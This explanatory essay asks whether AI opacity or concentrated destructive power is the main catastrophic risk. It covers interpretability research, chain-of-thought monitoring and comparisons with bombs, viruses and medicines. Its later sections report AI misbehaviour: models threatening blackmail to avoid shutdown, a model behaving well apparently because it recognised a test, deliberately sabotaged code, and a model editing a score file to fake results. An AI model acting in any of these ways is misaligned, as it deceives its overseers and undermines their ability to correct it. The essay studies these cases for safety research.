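# Is AI's opacity a danger of its own, or is the real danger a few people with destructive power?

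## The two views and the question between them

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many researchers in the field think very capable AI systems could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, or comparable damage to a civilisation. They disagree about where the danger comes from.

Some people think AI is dangerous because it is opaque. Developers train modern AI systems instead of programming them, and people cannot follow how these systems work well enough to explain, predict or check what they do. A system that is opaque in this way is called a "black box". Others think the danger comes from the people who control AI. On their view, AI belongs with nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens because it gives people the practical ability to kill on a vast scale, and understanding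 the system perfectly would not remove that ability.

### How developers train an AI system

Programmers write ordinary software as a list of instructions. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, gives the example of a food-delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed that feature. Nobody programs the behaviour of a model like Anthropic's Claude this way.

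Today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, describes a neural network as layers of connected processing units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. In the simplest case, a neuron multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and passes on the sum. Training adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake.

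A network with one neuron illustrates the training procedure. The neuron receives the numbers 2 and 1 through connections with weights 0.5 and 0.3, so its output is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3. If the right answer in the training data is 2, the training program measures the error, for instance as the squared difference (1.3 − 2)² = 0.49, and calculates how fast the error would change if each weight moved a little. For a squared error, this slope is twice the difference times the incoming number, which gives −2.8 for the first weight and −1.4 for the second. The program then moves each weight a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.05, the weights become 0.64 and 0.37, values that no engineer chose, and the same inputs now produce 1.65, which is closer to 2.

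Developers of large models run this kind of correction over billions of weights. In the main stage, pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples, and reward some outputs and penalise others based on human ratings or automatic checks of its answers, as in mathematics and computer code. Finally, they combine the model with other software, such as filters for harmful content or tools for browsing the web and carrying out tasks.

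Developers choose the data, the general design of the network, what to reward and what to filter out, but they don't choose the internal arrangement that results. In a network for recognising images, the early layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to faces, without any engineer having assigned those jobs. Amodei repeats a saying of his colleague Chris Olah that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the developer to a gardener who picks the species, the light and the trellis but cannot decide where each branch will go. Developers can't look up a line of code to find out why a model produced one word rather than another, which is why there is a field of research called interpretability that tries to understand a trained model's internal workings.

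### What each side holds

Amodei published his essay on 24 April 2025, according to *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025). He wrote that many of the risks people associate with generative AI "are ultimately consequences of this opacity". He reasons that developers who cannot see the mechanisms inside a model cannot predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out, and that the risks would be much easier to address if developers could see those mechanisms.

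Ten days earlier, in *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, had identified a different danger. He was writing about artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical system that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task. For him the basic issue is "the power conferred by the machines", which either people or runaway machines could wield, rather than whether the machines go rogue. ASI, he argues, would speed up the discovery of destructive technologies and reduce the skill and money needed to use them.

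Amodei and Nielsen are somewhat less opposed than the contrast between an opaque machine and a few people with destructive power implies. Amodei claims that *many* risks come from opacity, which leaves room for others. Nielsen objects both to readers who think he denies that ASI could escape control and to those who classify him as "worried about misuse". His notion of "power" includes the power of a machine that acts on its own, as well as human power.

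Their later essays support this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026), Amodei gives separate headings to the risk that AI systems act against humanity on their own, the risk that people use them to destroy, and the risk that people use them to seize power. Even if the problem of AI acting on its own were solved, he sees a serious risk of attacks with millions of casualties. He thinks the use of AI to seize power deserves even more worry than its use by small groups for destruction. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, calls loss of control important but considers it "a special case of too much concentrated destructive power". He still considers work on making AI systems controllable a necessary part of a larger task.

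### Misuse, misalignment and accident

Both sides need terms for the ways an AI system can cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the approach of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, groups these ways largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent.

Deliberate misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause, as when a hacker gets a model's help to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a system gives confident answers that hold up under scrutiny by its human overseers, even though it in some sense knows the answers are wrong. They use "know" broadly enough to include a bias ingrained by training. In an accident, nobody intends harm and the system pursues the aim it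 was meant to. For example, an AI system running a power grid has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a blackout.

Shah and colleagues add structural risks, which are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems and that nobody could have prevented by correcting a single person or system. They also warn that real cases will mix these types of risk. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights out of the laboratory.

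Opacity is not on this list. It is distinct from misalignment, since a model can have either problem without the other. Opacity is better understood as a risk factor, a condition that does no harm by itself but can make a harm more likely, larger or harder to detect. It matters most obviously for misalignment, because developers will struggle to correct a wrong goal they cannot see. Amodei extends the point to misuse, because developers who cannot look inside a model can find the tricks that defeat its safeguards only by trial.

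Alignment, conversely, does not prevent misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls a system aligned, in the narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want, even if what they want is harmful. The paper considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as future AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. It argues that misaligned AGI may take control from humanity, and that people who command aligned AGI may use it to dominate everyone else. It treats both catastrophes as serious possibilities but does not claim that either is inevitable or that avoiding one must cause the other.

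Holding both worries at once is not new either. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) compared the destructive potential of AI with that of nuclear weapons and divided the causes of catastrophic AI risk into intentional, structural, accidental and internal ones. The intentional cause is a malicious user, and the internal cause is the difficulty of controlling an AI system more intelligent than its makers. The two views differ on how much weight each of these causes deserves.

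### Three meanings of "distinctive"

The claim that opacity is a distinctive danger of AI can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

The novelty claim is that opacity is unique to AI. Amodei makes it when he calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". In a footnote to the same essay, he names other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain. None of these is a technology in the ordinary sense, so the footnote does not contradict him, but it shows how much the claim depends on what AI is compared with.

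Independence is the claim that opacity adds danger even when no human intends harm. To refute it, one would have to show that every plausible route from an opaque system to a catastrophe requires someone with bad aims.

Share is the claim that opacity accounts for more of the danger than human power does. It is by far the hardest claim to settle, partly because a single catastrophe can have several necessary causes. Suppose there were ten possible catastrophes. Six would need both a person with destructive power and an opaque system, three would need only the person, and one would need only the opaque system. Removing the human power would prevent nine of the ten, and removing the opacity would prevent seven. These add up to sixteen because six catastrophes are counted twice, so it makes no sense to divide the ten between the two causes. A sensible question is how much danger would remain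 if one of the causes were absent.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two:

- Someone may think that AI is opaque in a way no earlier technology was, and harmless for all that until a malicious person uses it, as a program that plays a board game by unreadable means is harmless. This is novelty alone.
- Someone may think that economies are just as opaque as neural networks, that both can do great damage which nobody intended, and that engineered pandemics are nevertheless the larger threat. This is independence alone.
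- Share alone is a stranger combination, but it is coherent if one counts only the danger that AI *adds*. Suppose that a few states already hold all the destructive power they will ever hold, and that they begin to guard their weapons with AI systems which nobody can check and which saboteurs learn to exploit. Every catastrophe would still need someone who meant harm, and opacity need not be peculiar to AI, yet opacity would explain the whole of the increase.

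Amodei asserts novelty, and his concern about AI systems that could deceive people or seek power on their own commits him to independence. He does not assert share, which would fit badly with his 2026 essay, where he sees great danger in people who command obedient machines. Nielsen accepts something close to independence, since he grants that a superintelligence could get out of control without any human wanting it to, although he does not attribute that danger to opacity in particular. But he objects to treating loss of control as the fundamental problem, and a defender of share would have to answer that objection. His argument does not depend on whether he accepts novelty.

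### Size and priority

Calling opacity central to AI safety makes a further claim, about priorities. The field has limited people and money, so its priorities depend on where additional work would do the most good. That depends on both the size of a danger and how much of it the additional work would remove. Suppose one danger carries 80 units of expected harm and another carries 20, and a hundred more researchers could reduce the larger by 1 per cent or the smaller by 10 per cent. They would prevent 0.8 units of harm by working on the larger danger and 2 units by working on the smaller.

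The plan by Shah and colleagues contains an example of the gap. They describe structural risks as "a much bigger category" than the others but leave them out of scope, because these risks often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to create. By "bigger" they seem to mean broader, and they give no estimate of expected deaths. They also leave out accidents, because they expect ordinary testing and safety engineering to keep severe ones rare. A government working from the same list could reasonably set different priorities, since it can create institutions and a developer mostly cannot.

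Nielsen's advice also depends on where additional effort would do the most good. In a postscript of June 2025 to his first essay, he grants that some alignment work is important, but he argues that companies will pay for most of it anyway because customers want products that behave well. He thinks an additional person would, "at the margin", nearly always do more good by strengthening governance and defences outside the companies. Amodei makes the same kind of argument when he urges more scientists to take up interpretability, because it gets less attention than the stream of new models and has to mature before AI becomes much more powerful. A reader could agree with Nielsen about which danger is larger and still agree with Amodei that too few people work on interpretability.

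## What it means for an AI system to be opaque

On one definition, a system is opaque when people can't explain, predict or check what it does. This definition doesn't specify which people, how much they would have to know, or which of the three things they want to do. Philosophers of science took up these questions before today's language models existed, because scientists had come to rely on computer simulations that nobody could check by hand.

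### Humphreys's definition

Much of the later debate starts from a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). The paper calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it. "Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge". Roughly, an element is relevant if the person would need it to judge whether the result is sound. Which elements are relevant will vary. For example, one mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of the justification even though another finds it too trivial to mention.

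Let E be the set of relevant elements and K(X, t) the set of elements that person X knows at time t. The process is opaque to X at t exactly when K(X, t) is missing at least one member of E. It is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know all of E.

Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the calculations are too fast and too complex for anyone to reproduce. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed doesn't matter, since a person can inspect the record of a calculation after it ends. The obstacle is the size of the calculation. If a language model has 100 billion weights and multiplies once by each of them to produce one word, a person doing one multiplication per second without sleeping would need almost 3,200 years to check that word.

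Whether a language model is essentially opaque therefore depends on which elements are relevant. If all 100 billion multiplications are, no human will ever know them all. If a short list of intermediate steps is enough, such as "the model identified the state as Texas", then the opacity is of the ordinary kind and research can reduce it. Interpretability researchers are working in the hope that a short list is enough. Creel argues that a person who had checked every step of a computation could still fail to understand how the steps combine to produce the result, which is a reason to want a short list in any case.

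Humphreys's definition is also all or nothing. An engineer who knows 90 per cent of the relevant steps and one who knows 10 per cent both face an opaque process, although the first is much better placed to find a fault. Humphreys mentions in a footnote that readers could define partial and full opacity for themselves. Partial opacity matters more for AI safety.

Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a time limit to the idea, so that a process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey its steps in time. This is sensible, because an explanation that takes researchers three months is of no use to an operator who has one minute to decide whether to shut a system down. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that people use "opacity" sometimes for a property of AI systems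 and sometimes for the situation of the humans who deal with them. Humphreys's definition makes it a relation between the two, so the same model can be more opaque to its users than to its developers.

### Why people cannot follow a language model

Suppose a hospital uses a commercial language model to summarise patients' records, and one summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. The model is opaque to both the doctor who reads the summary and the engineers who trained the model, because none of them knows all the steps that led to the omission. The doctor and the engineers lack this knowledge for different reasons.

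Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, as when a company withholds a model's weights and training data. The second is lack of technical skill, since a doctor given the weights, for example, would not know what to do with them. The third is the scale and complexity of machine learning, which prevent even experts with full access from understanding the system. In a passage Creel quotes, Burrell attributes this to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the way humans reason. The blog post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticises Burrell for never defining opacity itself, but treats her opacity of scale as a variant of Humphreys's.

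These sources of opacity need different remedies. The company could end the secrecy by publishing the weights or letting auditors in, and the hospital could make up for its lack of skill by hiring specialists. Neither step would explain how billions of weights turned a patient's record into an incomplete summary. When researchers call AI a black box, they usually mean this last problem.

Creel sets secrecy and lack of skill aside and divides up the opacity that troubles experts. She asks what a person knows about a computer program at three levels:

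- The *algorithm* is the set of logical rules by which the program turns an input into an output.
- The *realisation in code* is the way the written program carries out those rules. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways.
- The *run* is one actual use of the program, on particular hardware and with particular data.

A language model involves two algorithms. Engineers chose and understand the learning algorithm, which adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the model's error. The learned algorithm is the procedure the finished network follows when it performs a task such as summarising a record, and nobody wrote it down. Creel concludes that people who understand only the learning algorithm still lack transparency at the level of the algorithm.

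Engineers have a neural network's whole program and every weight. This helps less than it would with ordinary software, where a programmer can map the parts and say what each one does. A neural network's parts are tiny, simple and extremely numerous, and a map of them does not show how much each contributed to the result.

The run is often the easiest level to inspect. An engineer can look up the exact text that the hospital's software sent to the model, and may find that the software cut off the last page, which listed the allergy, because the record was too long. The engineer could then explain the error without knowing anything about the learned algorithm. Creel argues that a person can have transparency at any one of the three levels without the other two. Her example of a problem at the level of the run is a telescope carried by a balloon, in which cosmic rays flip bits of stored data.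 The result can then be wrong even if the algorithm and the code are both perfect.

### Explaining, predicting and checking

People who study an opaque system may want to explain one of its outputs, predict what it will do in new situations, or check what goals it pursues. The last matters most for misalignment. Researchers can succeed at one of these tasks and still fail at the others.

The missing page explains why the summary left out the allergy, but the hospital cannot tell from this how the model will handle records from a clinic that uses a different format, or whether training has produced a system that favours short, pleasant summaries over complete ones. Creel makes a similar point about tracing a single path through a program. If that path immediately ends in an error message, someone who followed it would know almost nothing about the rest of the program.

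Prediction without explanation is common. If the hospital compares 10,000 summaries with the original records and finds 20 missing allergies, it can expect about two in the next thousand summaries of similar records, without knowing what caused any of them. Creel's example is a 1978 political science model by Ray Fair, which predicts that the party in power will win re-election if the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, but it does not show what produces it. Predictions like this become unreliable when new cases stop resembling the old ones, and a forecaster who doesn't know the cause may not notice the change.

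A person can also know a system's goal but little else about it. Someone playing against a strong chess program knows that its goal is checkmate, but cannot predict its moves and often cannot explain them afterward.

Testing is an especially poor check on a system's aims. A system with an unintended aim may behave well in every test if good behaviour happens to serve that aim. Amodei likens trying to detect deception by talking with a model to asking a person whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. This weakness of testing is the main reason some researchers want to examine a system's internal workings.

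### Features, superposition and circuits

According to Amodei, researchers studying image-recognition networks between 2014 and 2020 found individual neurons that responded to things people have words for, such as cars or wheels. They could also see how some of these neurons worked together. For example, a car neuron responded when wheel neurons were active below where the car would be and other visual signals were also consistent with a car.

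Language models turned out to be harder to interpret. Amodei reports that a few of their neurons had a clear meaning, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. He and his colleagues call this superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons and the patterns overlap.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts. If we write the neurons' activity as a pair of numbers, "dog" could be the pattern (1, 0), "piano" (−0.5, 0.87) and "tax" (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these patterns are evenly spaced around a circle. If a text concerns a dog and a piano, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87). To test for a concept, we multiply each number in this pair by the matching number in the concept's pattern and add the products. This gives about 0.5 for "dog", about 0.5 for "piano" and about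 −1 for "tax", so only the two concepts in the text have positive scores.

A researcher who looked only at the first neuron would see 0.5, which is also what "dog" and "tax" produce together, so the neuron has no clear meaning on its own. When all three patterns are present at once, they add up to (0, 0) and the information disappears. Superposition works as long as only a few of the many possible concepts are present at a time.

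To undo the overlap, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activity from a long list of candidate patterns, using only a few at a time. Researchers call a pattern a feature when it matches a recognisable concept. Amodei's examples include a feature for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent. Because there are so many features, researchers use another AI system to label them.

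Researchers can also turn a feature up or down to see whether it affects behaviour. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Such tests matter because a feature might accompany a behaviour without helping to cause it.

A circuit is a group of features that act on one another. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In the circuit that researchers found, the word "Dallas" activates a Dallas feature, which activates a Texas feature through a part of the network that deals with one place being inside another. The Texas feature and a "capital" feature then together activate "Austin". A model could in principle skip the Texas step by having memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

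To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose the Texas feature and the capital feature each send a signal of 1 to the Austin feature, which becomes active only if the total exceeds 1.5. A sentence that only mentions Dallas activates the Texas feature, so the total is 1 and the Austin feature stays inactive. The question about the capital activates both features, which brings the total to 2, and the model answers "Austin".

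An account like this can be wrong, but researchers can test it. If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, replacing only the Texas feature with one for California should produce "Sacramento". If the model has memorised the answer, the replacement should make no difference.

### How much researchers can read

In April 2025, Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would make the 30 million at most about 3 per cent of the total. Researchers had found only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, though he expected a single model to contain millions.

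Amodei also described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027. Amodei bet that a dependable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years.

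*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (July 2026), describes a different way of reading a model. The researchers looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They call their method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of slopes.

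A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each layer its state is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers calculated how a small change in h would change the model's final state, at the same point in the text and at later points. They averaged these slopes over a thousand prompts to get a table J for each layer. The lens then gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score:

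lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here J · h estimates the final state that h tends to lead to, "norm" rescales that estimate, W is the table the model itself uses to turn its final state into scores for words, and "softmax" converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words form a readable list. Averaging across prompts separates a general tendency to mention something from the effect of one particular sentence. If a small change to h raises the score for "spider" by three times the size of the change in one prompt and by the same size as the change in another, the average effect is twice the size of the change.

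For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed as predicted in 70 per cent of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

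About 25 of these readable patterns are active at a time, and together they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance of the numbers in h. Yet they affect the model's answers far more than that share suggests. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's internal representation of each item into a readable part, with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping in another item's readable part put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

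The network does other work without these readable patterns. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width while the lens showed no numbers, so it was tracking line length in a way the lens could not read. When the researchers deleted the most active readable patterns throughout the middle layers, the model could still classify sentences and find facts in a passage, but its score on multi-step questions fell almost to zero.

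None of these figures measures how much of a model's behaviour researchers can explain. The 3 per cent is a fraction of a guessed number of concepts, the 10 per cent describes activity, and the 70 per cent comes from short questions that the researchers chose because they knew the intermediate step. The readable tenth of activity produces most of the behaviour in some tasks and almost none in others, so the 10 per cent does not imply that nine-tenths of behaviour is unexplained.

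The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues say that it captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely. The study also comes from the company that built the models, but Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

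### What a chain of thought reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, is the easiest part of a model's work to monitor because anyone can read it. Its value for safety depends on how closely it matches the processing that produces the answer.

Sometimes the steps a model writes out help produce its answer. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the most active readable patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 while it solved school mathematics problems. This hurt its performance much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. They think the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. If so, people who read the working can see steps that the answer depends on.

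A model's text can also leave out much of its reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in later layers, but the model wrote only the sentence. Anthropic calls this a central problem for anyone who wants to trust AI models, because people can usually read only what a model writes, and much of the reasoning happens silently. A chain of thought with nothing alarming in it is therefore weak evidence that the model did no alarming reasoning.

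A test of Sonnet 4.5 shows why this matters. The model played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Some earlier Claude models had threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. Before it wrote anything, however, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off the patterns connected with recognising a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

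Anthropic concludes that the earlier good behaviour may have depended partly on the model recognising the scenario as staged. Anthropic is right to be cautious, because switching off internal patterns could disturb a model in other ways too. But an evaluator could have predicted the model's behaviour in this test perfectly and still been wrong about what it would do in a situation it took to be real.

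The lens has also shown warning signs that were absent from a model's written output. Researchers at Anthropic trained one model in a way that led it to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary programming requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's response, even when the output looked unremarkable. It showed nothing similar for an unmodified model. These words would give an auditor good reason to distrust the model, but would not identify which line of code to fix. The researchers also knew what to look for because they had planted the problem themselves.

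Cases outside such planned tests are harder to interpret. In an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Anthropic takes the readouts as signs of what the model intended, but a single word is not enough to establish intent. The model could equally have been classifying what was happening in the file, just as "ERROR" appears when it reads faulty code that someone else wrote.

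## Whether AI is more opaque than weapons, pathogens and people

People made and used things they did not understand long before they trained neural networks, so whether Amodei is right that our ignorance about AI is almost without precedent in technology depends on what AI is compared with. Hydrogen bombs, laboratory viruses, common medicines, judges and secretive governments are all opaque to somebody, for different reasons.

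### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954, in a test code-named Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists had predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). The bomb released 15 megatons, about 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

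The designers had misjudged the fuel. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join together. Two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, fuse especially easily. The bomb contained a solid compound of deuterium and lithium, which produces tritium during the explosion when neutrons strike the lithium:

lithium-6 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium

Each number counts the particles in a nucleus. Tritium has three, so there are seven particles on each side. Only 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which has one more neutron, and the designers expected it to be inert. But the explosion produced neutrons fast enough to break up lithium-7 as well:

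lithium-7 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium + neutron

This reaction made extra tritium and left a neutron free to strike something else. Nielsen calls the result a deadly possibility "latent in nature" that a group of outstanding scientists failed to anticipate. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which concerns a legal dispute over the safety of a particle accelerator, also says the designers' model left out lithium-7, but it describes the missed reaction as lithium-7 losing a neutron and becoming lithium-6. The same mistake affected a later test, Castle Romeo, which yielded 11 megatons, three times the prediction. Another bomb in the series, Koon, fell far short of its predicted yield, according to *Operation Castle*, a page on the hobby site Sonicbomb.

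Scientists could close this gap afterwards. Once they knew that lithium-7 mattered, they could measure how often neutrons of different speeds break it up and add the result to their calculations. They had to do this only once, because lithium-7 behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a bomb, and its behavior hasn't changed since 1954. Nuclear explosions also leave physical traces that researchers can study much later. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Los Alamos, 2021) draws partly on work that determined the yield of the first nuclear explosion, in 1945, from bomb debris.

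The bomb's designers had left one reaction off a fairly short list of relevant ones. Ignorance about a neural network is different. Engineers already have every weight of a language model, so they can't make it intelligible by finding one missing number.

However, an explanation can give false confidence. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb trusted their explanation of how it worked and were wrong, whereas researchers who study a black box at least know that they do not understand it. *The Black Hole Case*, following Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, cites the Castle Bravo test as an example of incomplete modelling and considers whether physicists' assurances about the accelerator could contain a similar flaw. Suppose a theory puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of omitting something that would raise the danger to one in 100. The overall chance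 is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the theory's own figure.

### An unexpectedly lethal virus

In 2001 the Australian researchers Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw reported an attempt to make an infectious contraceptive for mice, a serious pest in Australia. They had altered the mousepox virus, which does not make people ill. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* reports that the altered virus killed all ten mice in the experimental group and more than 60 per cent of mice vaccinated against mousepox. Nielsen describes an engineered mousepox virus as 100 per cent lethal to vaccinated mice, a higher figure than in this experiment. Some of the researchers said the result completely surprised them. Critics later replied that earlier publications, including some by members of the same group, had given reason to expect it.

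This is closer to the situation with AI than Castle Bravo is. The mouse's immune system evolved without a design, and biologists can know many of its parts without being able to predict how changing one will affect the whole. The Federation of American Scientists notes that researchers genetically modify organisms in thousands of experiments a year, so some unexpected results are likely. Viruses also copy themselves and mutate, so software isn't the first thing that can copy itself and change.

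But a virus does not behave better because it is in a laboratory. The Los Angeles Times' *Creation of a Deadly Virus Sets Off Furor* reports that when scientists in St Louis later set out to make a highly lethal mousepox strain, it too killed vaccinated mice. Researchers may not foresee the result of an experiment on a virus, but they have no reason to suspect the virus of hiding anything. The blackmail test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that they have some reason to suspect a language model of doing so.

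### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century while its mechanism remained uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London uses these examples to argue that, in medicine, tested reliability can matter more than explanation.

The usual test of a treatment is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get it. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients who take a drug relapse, compared with 100 of 1,000 who take a placebo. Luck would rarely produce so large a difference, so the drug probably works, even if nobody knows how.

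London adds that plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. Those who took them developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Like the designers of Castle Bravo, these doctors relied on an incomplete theory.

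He argues that patients need correct diagnoses and treatments that work, and that where doctors know little about causes, careful testing justifies confidence better than an explanation does. A black-box system can pass such tests. A hospital that rejects a more accurate black box in favour of a simpler system must therefore show that patients gain something in return. Without such assurance, he writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". If 10,000 people have a tumour, a system that finds 95 per cent of tumours will find 500 more than one that finds 90 per cent.

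One reply is that patients benefit only if doctors use the system well. Suppose a black box is right in 95 per cent of cases, but doctors distrust it and follow it only half the time, choosing at random. Otherwise they rely on their own judgement, which is right in 85 per cent of cases, so overall they are right in 90 per cent. Patients would then be better off with a readable system that is right in 92 per cent of cases and that doctors always follow. *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* takes the middle position that explainability is one consideration among several, with no automatic priority.

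A more serious reply is that a test can show that a model's predictions are accurate without showing that it is safe to base a decision on them. In a well-known case, a neural network that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death gave people with asthma a lower risk than the general population. This was accurate, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. If a hospital had used the scores to decide who could do without intensive care, it could have killed some of them. London answers that the network was right about who dies under standard care, and that hospitals should use it only for the question it was tested on.

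I think this answer is correct, but it limits how far London's argument extends. He wants regulators to restrict each system to specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and to require further checks as conditions change. That is feasible for a program that reads scans. But a general-purpose model that writes software and acts on the internet will encounter tasks that nobody listed in advance, and his own rule does not justify relying on it for those tasks.

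### Whether people are just as opaque

A judge who refuses bail can give reasons, but nobody can inspect the process in the judge's brain that led to the refusal. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three co-authors argue that critics hold software to a standard that people do not meet. They are concerned with programs that help to make decisions about matters such as bail, parole and credit. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their argument to two premises:

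1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that opaque AI be more transparent.

Zerilli and his co-authors support the first premise with evidence that people often misunderstand their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. Prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as it affects jurors. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if he said he had to make copies, although everyone else in the queue did too.

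Zerilli and his co-authors think we normally want people to explain their decisions in terms of beliefs and desires. For example, Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, and a description of her neurons would not help. Software can give a similar explanation. An insurer's program might tell a driver that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if he had done no more than 10 per cent of his driving at night. They think this is enough, and that how much transparency we demand should depend on what is at stake, regardless of whether a person or a machine decides. They would allow a stricter standard for machines if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

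In three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found this double standard in practice, with people demanding less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports their explanation that people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. This supports Zerilli's account of why the double standard exists, but it does not settle which standard should change, because we may be asking too little of judges.

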